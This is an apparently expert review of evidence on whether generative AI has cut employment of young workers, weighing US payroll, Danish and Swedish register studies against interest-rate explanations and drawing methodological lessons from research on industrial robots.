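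Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment of young workers fell in those most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed, which a shock to graduates cannot explain. Where more than 70% have degrees, however, young employment declined overall and exposure made less difference, which would fit a general problem in graduate hiring. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over the past three years for young people both with and without degrees. It takes this as a sign that AI is not the main cause, since non-graduates are less exposed, but the same finding counts equally against an explanation that applies only to graduates.

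More payroll data of the same kind may not settle the matter, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has a degree share above 35%. That leaves no graduate occupations with very low exposure to compare against.

### Trends before ChatGPT

Researchers commonly assess parallel trends by checking whether the groups moved alike beforehand, according to *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a survey of the method. A difference in these earlier movements is called a pre-trend.

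Passing the check is weaker evidence than it looks. *An Effective Treatment Approach to Difference-in-Differences with General Treatment Patterns* (2022) warns that such tests often have low power, meaning they miss real differences. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) argues that parallel trends before a treatment can also make a result look more reliable than it is if the comparison group then departs from its own earlier trend. This would be a concern for the payroll study if the 10% growth among young workers in less exposed jobs was itself unusual.

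The payroll data fail the check. In November 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that exposure had not meaningfully predicted young people's employment in earlier years, including during the pandemic. In the August 2026 version, they report that it had. Young employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, because office workers could work from home. This gain had disappeared by November 2022, and by June 2026 relative employment in the most exposed occupations was about 17 points below its 2018–19 level.

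Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a pandemic boom should stop unwinding once it is back where it started, whereas this decline continued for more than three years. A sceptic could reply that the decline was slightly slower after ChatGPT's release than before it. The relative position fell 13 points in the 29 months before the release, or about 5.4 points a year, and 17 points in the 43 months after it, or about 4.7 a year. Extending the earlier trend would therefore show no AI effect.

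Extending the line is probably too harsh, because a correction usually slows as it nears its end. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) proposes a middle position, which assumes that the later departures from parallel trends were no worse than the earlier ones, provided the earlier ones fell within a limit set in advance. A rough version would allow a departure of up to 13 points after 2022 and leave about 4 of the 17 points for AI. But many researchers would set the limit below 13 points, and under the proposal they would then have to abandon the comparison.

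### The interest-rate explanation

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that the rate increases caused most of the decline. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI models, but anyone can check the dates they rely on. Online job advertisements for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. Nearly half of the employment decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI released the business version of ChatGPT that August. At the end of 2023, fewer than 6% of large businesses told the Census Bureau that they were using AI to produce goods or services, though the question probably missed some office use.

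Their other argument is that a general hiring freeze can look like a loss specific to young workers. If an occupation has 100 workers of each age from 22 to 65 and hiring stops for a year with no layoffs, everyone gets a year older and no new 22-year-olds arrive. The 22–25 group shrinks from 400 to 300, a fall of 25%. The 26–30 group still has 500 people, because the 25-year-olds who turn 26 replace the 30-year-olds who turn 31.

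The same arithmetic weakens one argument for AI as the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. If hiring of 22-year-olds fell by 20% and stayed at that lower level, the 22–25 group would keep shrinking for four years, until it was 20% smaller. A single drop in hiring in 2022 could therefore produce a steadily widening employment gap. But interest rates are a weaker explanation for why hiring stayed low after rates came down.

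Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates are mostly not the ones most exposed to AI. Construction, for example, depends heavily on interest rates but has little AI exposure. Controlling for this sensitivity barely changes the gap (second row of the table above). Both sides cite the same research on interest rates, by Zens and co-authors, but it is weak evidence for either because it relies on shocks from before 2020, mostly reflects goods-producing industries, and does not separate young workers from old.

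In their reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also conceded that the relative decline within firms became noticeable only in 2024, and they now think other causes explain at least part of the earlier fall. AI is a more plausible cause of a decline that began in 2024 than of one that began the month after ChatGPT's release. In response to the objection about age bands, they note that the gap also appears in jobs that do not require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, where exposed and unexposed occupations are more alike in how much they depend on new entrants.

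Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, tested the timing with monthly unemployment insurance records. The risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, from an unusually low point, and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. Frank and colleagues call the launch a "faulty natural experiment". In a regression that dates the treatment to November 2022, the estimated effect of exposure is large, but it disappears when the regression lets interest rates affect exposed occupations differently.

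The warning about the launch date is sound. The case for interest rates is weaker, because rates rose in 2022 and stayed high for some time, so any cause that appeared in 2022 and persisted would fit the data about as well. The records also cover only people who lost a job and could claim benefits, so they omit graduates whom no firm ever hired, and the payroll gap consists of missing hires. For new graduates, Frank and colleagues used LinkedIn profiles instead. They found that the classes of 2021 and later entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and that this gap opened before ChatGPT.

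*You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Tucker, gives an intermediate estimate based on employers' administrative records. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the most exposed industries over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Tucker attributes at most a quarter of the relative decline to interest-rate shocks and finds signs of earlier shifts around the start of the pandemic. In a study reported by CIO Dive, Rodgers and Kassens describe a "low-hire, low-fire" economy that is hard on first-time job seekers. They link about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills.

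Remote work is another possible explanation. Using online profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that it accounted for much of the apparent link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same regression on payroll data and found that AI exposure still had an effect, while the effect of remote work disappeared. Nobody has shown why the results differ.

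### How far national data agree

ADP's clients are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau. From 2022 to 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by 13.2 points in the payroll sample. The gap in the survey was 2.2 points, and its confidence interval includes zero.

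The payroll data and the survey agree closely in professional services, information and finance, where the gap is 23.1 points in the payroll data and 21.3 in the survey. They disagree in education, health and public administration, where exposed occupations are 7.4 points behind in the payroll data but 24.5 points ahead in the survey. The Census Bureau revised its population weights in 2024, which explains some of the difference. The result still looks solid for white-collar business, but doubtful for the economy as a whole.

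The monthly Current Population Survey is more timely but small, with only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in a typical month. In *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, a Dallas Fed article, Atkinson and Yamco smoothed the data over 12 months and found that the employment share of 20- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. Fewer young people were moving straight into these jobs from outside the workforce, and, as in the payroll data, layoffs did not explain the fall. Since the age group is about 9% of the labour force, they calculate that the decline could have added at most 0.1 percentage points to national unemployment. They also warn that education, or something else related to exposure, could be the cause.

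Fortune reported in March 2026 that J. Scott Davis of the Dallas Fed had likewise found that experienced workers in AI-exposed industries were doing well while young workers were not.

*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses a triple difference, which takes the gap in employment growth between exposed and other occupations among young workers and subtracts the same gap among older workers. The paper uses the Current Population Survey to compare 2022 with July 2025 through September 2026. Young workers' employment was flat in exposed occupations and grew by 7.9 log points in others, a gap of −7.7 log points. Among workers aged 30 to 49, employment growth was 5.0 log points higher in exposed occupations than in others. The triple difference is therefore −12.7 log points, and about two-fifths of it comes from the stronger growth in exposed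 occupations among older workers.

Up to June 2025, the same calculation gives −1.8, well within the margin of error. A gap that opened in mid-2025 would fit AI as the cause better than a rise in interest rates in 2022, though the survey is too small to rule out a moderate gap before then. The estimate is also sensitive to weighting. It shrinks from −12.7 to −2.0 if every combination of occupation, state and month counts equally instead of in proportion to its number of workers.

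Meng and Chen get a firmer result from employer records, with a triple difference of −17.8 log points by the end of 2025. When they applied the same exposure ranking to earlier downturns, they got −16.8 in the 2001 recession and its aftermath and −19.3 in the 2008–09 recession, neither of which had anything to do with language models. Young people in jobs that score high on AI exposure seem to lose ground whenever hiring is weak.

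However, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs in both earlier episodes but not in the recent one. The recent figure is also far outside the range for ordinary periods between 2004 and 2019, and the country has not been in a recession. Atkinson and Yamco studied how many labour-market entrants find work and concluded that the recent pattern was not typical of past business cycles. Such a gap can therefore arise without AI, but the earlier episodes do not explain what caused this one without a recession.

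In another Dallas Fed article, *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, Dodini and Smith go further in attributing changes in the job market to AI. They compared job advertisements in Texas for more and less automatable occupations within the same industry. For each 10-point difference in the share of tasks that AI automates, advertisements had fallen by 5% by the end of 2023 and by about 8% by early 2025, relative to less exposed occupations. They estimate that AI reduced total online job advertisements in Texas by 2.6% in 2025. This estimate in effect assumes that AI didn't change the number of advertisements for unexposed jobs. Their comparison also assumes that advertisements for the two groups followed the same trend until November 2022. Iscenko and Curto Millet, using data from the same supplier, Lightcast, found that national advertisements for exposed occupations were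 already falling in spring 2022. Comparing within industries removes some of that earlier decline, but perhaps not all of it.

All these studies measure what AI could do or what people use it for in an occupation, not whether a given employer adopted it. ADP anonymises the firms in its data, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not match them to records of AI adoption and instead grouped states by Claude use per worker. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19% in the states that used Claude most, and fell least in the states that used it least. This is consistent with an AI effect, but heavy Claude users are probably concentrated in states with large technology industries, which were also the most vulnerable when that industry stopped hiring. Separating the two explanations requires data on individual employers, which Danish and Swedish registers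 provide.

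## Evidence from Danish and Swedish registers

Denmark and Sweden keep monthly records of nearly every job, including the worker and the employer. In Denmark, two economists added a measure of who uses AI, which the US payroll data lack. In Sweden, researchers repeated the US comparison of occupations for the whole country, but without data on which employers use AI.

### Danish workers who use chatbots

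*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) covers 11 occupations with high exposure to chatbots, including software developers, accountants, office clerks and teachers. In late 2024 Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 workers to a survey through their official digital mailboxes. It could match 24,796 complete answers, from workers at about 7,000 workplaces, to records of their pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

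Only about 22% of those invited are in the final sample, so AI enthusiasts might be overrepresented. To check, Humlum and Vestergaard offered randomly chosen groups prizes of different sizes. Larger prizes raised the response rate by two or three percentage points, and the answers hardly changed. This is reassuring, but it provides little evidence about people whom no prize would have persuaded to respond.

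Humlum and Vestergaard compare people in the same occupation who do and do not use chatbots. If higher interest rates depress hiring of software developers, they affect both groups, so the comparison avoids much of the dispute over the US payroll study. Its identifying assumption is that without chatbots, users and non-users in the same occupation would have seen similar changes in pay and hours.

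Chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than similar non-users whose employers did not encourage them, and other users earned about 4% more than the same group. These gaps existed before ChatGPT's release, and the change since November 2022 is close to zero. Earlier research found similar gaps for other tools. In 1993 Alan Krueger found that workers who used computers earned more, and in 1997 John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke found a similar premium for workers who used pencils, which suggested that such premiums may not be caused by the tools themselves.

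The 95% confidence intervals exclude average effects on pay above 2%. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect among daily users or among people who reported saving more than an hour on days when they used a chatbot. None of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect, but the intervals for single occupations are much wider.

Users reported saving about 3% of their working hours on average. The study would have detected a 3% rise in pay. But its first version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), cites estimates that workers receive only 5% to 15% of a firm's productivity gains. Even at 15%, a 3% gain would raise pay by less than half a per cent, too little for the study to detect. The result therefore rules out large effects on pay but is weak evidence about productivity.

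The 2% limit also depends on how the model treats trends. Users' pay was already growing slightly faster than other workers' before ChatGPT, so the model gives it a separate trend, which can absorb part of an effect that builds up slowly. The month-by-month estimates leave out this trend and rule out effects above 3%, which is the safer limit for a gradual effect.

One outcome that did change was the number of hours users worked in their newest occupation, which by December 2024 had risen by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users. The earnings of users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. Chatbots may have helped people enter better-paid occupations, but people who had just started a new job may also have had more reason to use a chatbot.

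### Workplaces that encourage chatbots

About 43% of the workers said their employer encouraged them to use chatbots, and Humlum and Vestergaard compared their workplaces with the rest. Firm age, size, productivity and private ownership explain only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement among firms employing the same occupation. That makes encouragement a better basis for comparison than a worker's own choice to use chatbots, although management quality, which the registers do not record, could still affect the results.

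Employment in the surveyed occupations changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at other workplaces, and the estimates exclude effects above 2%. The share of workers aged 22 to 25 also did not fall faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, and the estimates exclude a difference of more than a third of a percentage point.

Yet Danish employment of young people did fall in several exposed occupations, including software development, law and marketing, much as in the United States. Across the 11 occupations, the share of young workers fell by about 0.6 percentage points from about 8%. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that AI adoption could explain about a quarter of this decline. If the share fell by a third of a point at each of the 43% of workplaces that encouraged chatbots, the overall fall would be 0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 points.

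That calculation assumes that chatbots had no effect at the other workplaces, but 47% of workers there had used them, compared with 83% where employers encouraged use. If the loss of young workers is instead proportional to the share of staff who use chatbots, the 36-point gap in use corresponds to a loss of up to 0.33 points, and a workplace where everyone used chatbots would lose up to 0.9 points. About 60% of all respondents had used them, so the overall loss would be up to 0.55 points, nearly the whole decline. These upper limits come from the extreme end of the confidence interval, and the central estimate is near zero. The Danish data therefore favour other causes, but they rule out AI less firmly than the figure of 0.14 suggests.

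### What changed between the two versions

Humlum and Vestergaard's 2026 version excludes a smaller range of effects than the 2025 one, although it has six more months of data.

| | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Records run to | June 2024 | December 2024 |
| Average effects on pay that the estimates exclude | Above 1% | Above 2% |
| Users compared with | All non-users | Non-users whose employers did not encourage chatbots |
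| Workplaces compared by | Share of staff using chatbots | Whether the employer encourages chatbots |
| Workplace outcomes | Pay, hours, existing staff | Also young workers' share of jobs, hiring and departures |

The newer model estimates 2023 and 2024 separately and compares users with a smaller group, which probably explains the wider margin. In 2025 Humlum and Vestergaard also treated employers' policies as a near-experiment. In the 2026 version they claim only that an employer's policy is more plausibly unrelated to a worker's prospects than the worker's own choice is.

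Humlum and Vestergaard's interpretation changed more than their estimates between the two versions. In the 2025 version, they concluded that predictions of imminent upheaval in the labour market were mistaken. In the 2026 version, they argue that AI is already reorganising work in ways that pay and hours do not yet reflect. About 17% of users whose employers promoted chatbots had taken on new tasks because of them, compared with about 8% of users whose employers did not. Some teachers, for example, now spend time detecting homework written by AI. Among users who saved time, 85% spent some of it on other tasks. These are workers' own reports, so they are weaker evidence than the registers.

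### Better firms adopt first

Selection is a larger problem for studies of productivity, because firms that adopt AI tend to be better run already. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, used surveys of more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States from 2019 to 2024. Output per worker was roughly 20% higher at firms that used AI, but these firms also invested about 65% more per employee, so few economists would attribute the whole 20% to AI.

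To separate AI's effect from firms' other strengths, Aldasoro and colleagues matched each European firm with American firms of the same sector and size that were similar in innovation, investment, management and financing. They used the share of those American firms that used AI as a proxy for the European firm's own choice. This removes one source of bias, because a European manager's talent cannot influence what American firms do. They estimate that AI raises labour productivity by 4%, with the gains concentrated in medium and large firms, and find no job losses.

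The design assumes that a high adoption rate among similar American firms is associated with higher productivity in Europe only because of AI. This assumption could fail if the same kinds of firm also benefited more from cloud computing or other software. The study compares productivity levels across firms, not changes within them, so any lasting difference that the controls miss is attributed to AI. The survey question combined "big data analytics and artificial intelligence", starting three years before ChatGPT, so the 4% is not an estimate for generative AI.

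Siedschlag and Duran (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity*, studied Irish firms from 2013 to 2024. They matched firms that adopted AI with similar firms that had not, and tracked the difference between them in the years after adoption. The average gains were small, delayed and short-lived, but they were larger and lasted longer at firms that used AI for marketing, administration or IT security. However, the groups are smaller when adopters are split by use, and firms that choose a particular use may differ in other ways.

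A smaller gain would be expected if part of the 4% in the European study reflected selection, because following firms over time removes their permanent advantages from the estimate. The two studies also differ in country and period, so the comparison is only suggestive. The delay in the gains fits the productivity J-curve, but their fading fits it less well.

### Misreporting, rivals and anticipation

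Adoption is also hard to measure. Humlum and Vestergaard count anyone who has ever used a chatbot for work as a user, so a person who tried one twice counts the same as a daily user. Such errors make users and non-users look more alike than they are and tend to pull the estimate towards zero. They also checked each worker's answer about their employer's policies against those of colleagues at the same workplace. The answers agreed closely, and using the colleagues' reports did not change the employment results.

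Non-adopters may also lose business to adopters. If one law firm adopts AI, wins clients from a rival and hires ten people while the rival lays off ten, the comparison shows a gap of 20 jobs although total employment has not changed. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* lists this as a reason to expect smaller gains for an industry than for the firms in it that adopt AI.

The Danish data showed no gap between users and non-users that such losses could have inflated. Humlum and Vestergaard use a model of the labour market to argue that chatbots also had little effect on non-users. In the model, adopters affect others only by changing their own output or employment, so if neither changes, nobody else gains or loses.

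The model assumes that chatbots have effects only where people use them, which is false if firms act in anticipation. Suppose every law firm in a city stops hiring trainees because its partners expect AI to do that work within a few years. Adopters and non-adopters cut hiring equally, so comparing them shows no effect, although expectations about AI caused the whole decline. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge this bias and name anticipatory hiring freezes as a possible cause of the fall in young people's employment. Comparing occupations would detect such a freeze, because the freeze would affect exposed occupations more than others, whether or not a given firm had adopted AI.

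### The US design applied to Sweden

Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, using the monthly declarations that Swedish employers file with the tax authority. The data cover all employees from January 2019 to June 2025. They followed the within-firm version of the US study and used their own exposure index to identify the most exposed quarter of occupations.

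Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in more exposed occupations was on average 1% lower after ChatGPT's release, relative to less exposed occupations. The gap widened to 5.5% in the first half of 2025. It was 4.9% for workers aged 26 to 30, while employment of workers over 50 rose by 1.3%. The figure for the youngest group is close to the latest within-firm estimate for the most exposed occupations in the US data, 5.3 log points, though the two studies define exposure differently.

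Lodefalk and colleagues used timing to separate the effect of AI from that of monetary policy. Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, began raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. A fall in job advertisements caused by higher rates should have begun in April, and one caused by AI after November. In 4.6 million advertisements on the country's largest recruitment site, postings for the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 12% relative to others after the rate rise. They fell by a further 6% after ChatGPT's release, but this second drop could be due to chance. Lodefalk and colleagues conclude that the broad decline in advertisements reflects monetary policy.

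The test's result depends on the choice of exposure index. With the index by Eloundou and colleagues, the relative fall was about 2% after the rate rise and 9% after ChatGPT, and only the second was statistically significant. The seven-month gap between the two events also doesn't fully separate their effects. The first increase was only a quarter of a point, and the Riksbank kept raising rates until they reached 4% in September 2023, so much of the effect of higher rates would have arrived after ChatGPT.

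The employment estimates compare occupations within firms, so they do not rely on this test. But the comparison still includes the effect of interest rates if firms cut junior office jobs first when credit is expensive.

The parallel trends assumption also fails before ChatGPT in every age group, and the differences in that period are about as large as the average effect of 1%. Among young workers, employment in exposed occupations had been rising relative to other jobs, so extending that trend would make the later fall look larger. But as in the US data, part of the fall could be the end of an earlier boom.

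A more serious problem is that the occupation codes end in 2023. Each worker keeps the last recorded code, so a 22-year-old cashier in 2023 who had become a programmer by 2025 could still count as a cashier. Such errors would reduce measured employment in exposed occupations most for the youngest workers and hardly at all for those over 50, which is the pattern in the results. Lodefalk and colleagues say that missing codes explain part of the later decline in their descriptive charts. They argue that the effect on their main estimates is limited, because only 13% of young people who first appear in the data in 2023 worked in the most exposed occupations. That addresses newcomers with missing codes, but not workers whose codes are out of date. The 5.5% figure is provisional until newer codes are available.

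### Why the Danish and US findings differ

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. The US payroll study compared young workers in exposed occupations with other young workers. The Danish study compared cuts to young workers at employers that encouraged AI with cuts at employers in the same field that did not. Young workers in exposed occupations can fall behind even if employers that encourage AI cut them no more than other employers do, and both seem to be true in Denmark. The totals also agree, since the 11 Danish occupations kept a steady 20% of all hours worked and total employment in exposed US occupations has not collapsed.

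The groups studied also differ. The Danish pay results cover people of all ages who worked in one of the 11 occupations in mid-2024, so they leave out graduates who were not hired. The workplace comparison includes young workers, but in October 2022 about half of those aged 22 to 25 in these occupations were office clerks and only 8% were software developers. A slump in hiring young programmers would therefore barely change the Danish average.

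The dates of the data matter at least as much. The Danish records end in December 2024, which may be too early to show an effect. In the US payroll data, the relative decline within firms became noticeable only in 2024, the gap Meng and Chen measured opened in mid-2025, and most of the Swedish decline came in 2024 and 2025. The Danish study also appeared 15 months after its last data, too late for a policy meant to respond within a year.

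Labour market institutions are a weaker explanation. Hiring and firing cost little in Denmark, much as in the United States, and Danish workers use chatbots about as often as American ones. Workers in most of the Danish occupations negotiate pay at least partly within the firm, and the results were no different for teachers, whose pay is set centrally.

Institutions may matter more in Sweden, where the law on layoffs favours long-serving employees and so pushes cuts onto the young. This could produce a gap between age groups even without AI. Lodefalk and colleagues report that Antti Kauhanen and Petri Rouvinen applied the same within-firm design in Finland and found no decline among young workers in AI-exposed jobs. Nobody has explained why the two countries differ. Extending the Danish comparison through 2026 would show whether workplaces that encourage AI have since begun to hire fewer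 young people than other workplaces.

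## Industrial robots: from local comparisons to the whole economy

The Danish, Swedish and US studies of AI all compare groups, so they cannot measure an effect that every group shares. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) had the same problem when they studied industrial robots in the United States in *Robots and Jobs*, and they estimated both local and national effects. An industrial robot is a reprogrammable machine that does manual work such as welding or packing without an operator. American industry had about 0.4 robots per thousand workers in the early 1990s and 1.4 in the late 2000s.

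### Predicting robots area by area

Nobody records how many robots each part of the country has. Acemoglu and Restrepo had counts by industry for whole countries, and they knew the industry mix of 722 US commuting zones, which are groups of counties that roughly form one labour market. They combined the two in what economists call a shift-share measure:

exposure of an area = sum over all industries of (the industry's share of the area's jobs × the rise in robots per thousand workers in that industry)

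Suppose robots per thousand workers rise by 50 in car making and by 2 in food processing, and stay at zero elsewhere. A town with 10% of its jobs in car making and 20% in food processing has an exposure of 0.1 × 50 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.4 robots per thousand workers. A town with 1% in car making and 10% in food processing has an exposure of 0.7. The measure assumes that car plants in different states adopt robots at the same rate.

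American firms may also buy robots for reasons that affect employment directly. If car workers' unions push up wages, for example, carmakers may both install robots and cut jobs, and all of the cuts would be wrongly attributed to the robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted American adoption from adoption in the same industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics. A variable used this way is called an instrument. An American wage dispute should not affect Danish factories, so adoption trends common to the United States and Europe are more likely to reflect better technology. To construct the instrument, they applied the European figures to each American area's industry mix in 1970, before robots could have changed it.

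The identifying assumption is that without robots, employment in more and less exposed areas would have changed in the same way. It would fail if the industries that adopted robots in Europe and America were also losing out to Chinese imports in both places. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that these industries mostly were not, and controlling for Chinese imports barely changed the results. Exposure to robots also did not predict changes in employment or wages between 1970 and 1990. The US payroll study of young workers got a weaker result from its own check.

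### The local effect

Between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of an area's population that was employed by 0.39 percentage points, and wages by 0.77%, relative to other areas. One robot per thousand workers is 0.6 robots per thousand people, so 3.9 fewer employed people per thousand is a loss of about six local jobs per robot.

Most of those six people worked outside manufacturing, which accounted for only about a third of the fall in employment. Much of the rest came in construction, shops and personal services, whose customers had less to spend. Comparing factories with shops in the same town would have missed these losses. Comparing whole areas captures spillovers within each area but misses those that cross its borders.

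The estimates depend somewhat on the end date. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the period to 2014, the employment effect shrank by about 40% and the wage effect grew by about 40%, possibly because lower wages had brought some jobs back.

### Germany

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the same design to 402 German areas from 1994 to 2014. Germany used far more robots than the United States, and the average area's exposure rose by 4.6 robots per thousand workers. Each robot reduced manufacturing employment by about 1.7 jobs, but areas with more robots gained about 2.0 jobs per robot outside manufacturing, so total employment hardly changed.

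Most of the new jobs were in services that firms buy, such as IT, cleaning and security. In the United States, by contrast, robots reduced employment in local services. Nobody has fully explained the difference, but Dauth and colleagues found that German manufacturing lost more jobs where unions were weaker. German factories mostly kept their existing staff and moved them to new tasks. They hired fewer young people, so more young people started their careers in services.

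In Germany, unlike in the United States, manufacturing employment was already growing faster in the areas that later became more exposed to robots, which weakens the design. If that trend would have continued without the robots, the true loss of manufacturing jobs was larger than the estimated 1.7 per robot.

### Criticism of shift-share designs

Economists have used shift-share measures for decades but only recently worked out what makes them valid. *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2025) describes two ways to justify one. Either the measure uses many shifts that are unrelated to other causes of the outcome, or its shares are unrelated to those causes.

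The robot studies have trouble justifying their design by either the industry shocks or the local industry shares. Acemoglu and Restrepo's US study covers 19 industries, and car making alone had 38% of the robots, so anything else that happened to carmakers in those years could distort the estimate. They found similar effects when they separated cars from other industries. Justifying the design by the shares requires assuming that whatever made Detroit a car city in 1970 affected its employment after 1990 only through robots, which is hard to believe. Controls deal with part of this problem, but the result depends on which ones are included. The employment effect is about 30% smaller without a control for textiles, paper and printing, which were declining for other reasons.

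Adão and co-authors raised another objection in 2019, which concerns the margin of error. Two car towns in different states suffer from the same slump in car sales, but the usual formula treats them as two independent pieces of evidence and so makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Dauth and colleagues recalculated their margins with a method that allows for this:

| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers on German employment, 1994–2014 | Estimate | Usual standard error | Corrected standard error |
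|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | −0.47% | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Outside manufacturing | +0.72% | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| All employment | +0.07% | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The loss in manufacturing and the gain elsewhere are both statistically significant with the usual standard errors, but neither is with the corrected ones. The finding about total employment is more robust, because the corrected confidence interval, about −0.3% to +0.4%, excludes a loss as large as the American one of roughly 1%. Acemoglu and Restrepo made a similar correction, which changed their margins of error little.

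### The missing intercept

Even a perfect local estimate would leave out the shared effect. Suppose a technology changes employment in each occupation by

a + b × exposure

where exposure runs from 0 to 1. The number *a* is the effect on an occupation with no exposure at all, which the technology can still reach through prices, incomes and competition for jobs. Now compare an occupation with an exposure of 0.8 with one at 0.2. The difference is (a + 0.8b) − (a + 0.2b) = 0.6b, so *a* cancels out, whatever its size. Comparing hundreds of occupations in a regression does the same thing. The effect on total employment is a + b × average exposure, with each occupation weighted by its size, and the comparison provides only the second part.

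A regression's intercept, the predicted change at zero exposure, combines *a* with the effects of everything else that moved all occupations together, such as a recession or population growth, so it cannot isolate *a*.

The table shows two invented economies. Both start with 100 workers in each of three occupations, whose exposures are 0, 0.5 and 1, so average exposure is 0.5.

| | a | b | Jobs at exposure 0 | Jobs at exposure 0.5 | Jobs at exposure 1 | Total jobs |
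|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper output raises demand everywhere | +10% | −20% | 110 | 100 | 90 | 300 |
| Lost income lowers demand everywhere | −5% | −2% | 95 | 94 | 93 | 282 |

In the first economy, AI makes legal and accounting work much cheaper, and customers spend the savings on other things. The most exposed occupation falls 20 points behind the least exposed, yet total employment does not change. In the second, displaced workers cut their spending, and employers in every occupation stop hiring. The gap between occupations is only 2 points, but 6% of all jobs disappear.

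A benefit triggered when exposed occupations fell 15% behind others would start in the first economy but not in the second. The 19% gap among young workers in the US payroll study is a relative effect of this kind. The German result for total employment is also relative, because it compares areas. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2018) state in *Adjusting to Robots*, the slides for an earlier version of the study, that getting to aggregate effects "needs a model". The finding that robots did not reduce employment in exposed German areas relative to others therefore does not establish that they did not reduce employment in Germany as a whole.

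### Scaling up with a model

Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model to estimate the effects that local comparisons miss. In the model, areas sell goods to one another but buy services such as haircuts locally. When Detroit's factories install robots, buyers across the country get cheaper cars and shareholders across the country receive the profits, including those in areas without robots.

Acemoglu and Restrepo first took some of the model's numbers from other research. They assumed, for example, that a robot cuts the cost of a task by 30% and does the work of three people, and they set how readily buyers switch between one area's goods and another's. They then estimated how strongly people's willingness to work responds to wages and how quickly robot services become more expensive as local demand grows. To do this, they solved for the values that made the model reproduce the local estimates,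 −0.39 points for employment and −0.77% for wages. Finally, they calculated what would happen in the model if robots increased by one per thousand workers nationwide.

| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | Relative to other areas | Whole country, from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of population in work | −0.39 points | −0.20 points |
| Wages | −0.77% | −0.42% |
| Jobs lost per robot | about 6 | 3.3 |
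| Jobs lost from 120,000 more robots | 756,000 | 400,000 |

In the notation above, average exposure is 1 and *b* is −0.39, so *a* must be about +0.19. The shared gain cancels about half of the local loss. But the +0.19 comes from the model and its assumed numbers, not from data on the national economy.

The model implies that the stock of robots would have grown by 136%, close to the actual growth of 139%. This is some evidence for the model, though it doesn't test how gains spread between areas. Acemoglu and Restrepo also report that varying the main assumptions did not change the national results much. However, all the variations use the same model, which leaves out new kinds of work that might appear slowly in response to automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo advise more caution about the national figures than about the local ones.

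The model also requires people's willingness to work to respond strongly to wages. Its solution implies that if wages fell by 1% relative to prices, people would want to work about 6% less, other things being equal. Acemoglu and Restrepo consider this consistent with short-run movements in employment and wages, but it is a strong assumption over 14 years.

For AI, the estimated effect on national employment can be positive or negative depending on the assumptions. Huang (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the robot research design to study the spread of machine learning, machine vision and similar tools from 2010 to 2021, before generative AI. In areas with one standard deviation more exposure, the employment-to-population ratio fell by 0.98 percentage points and wages fell by 2.3%, relative to other areas. Huang then built a model that matches these local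 losses exactly. In the model, if AI cuts costs by 27%, one more AI-using firm per thousand raises the national employment-to-population ratio by 0.14 points. With smaller savings, the effect turns negative, down to −0.20 points.

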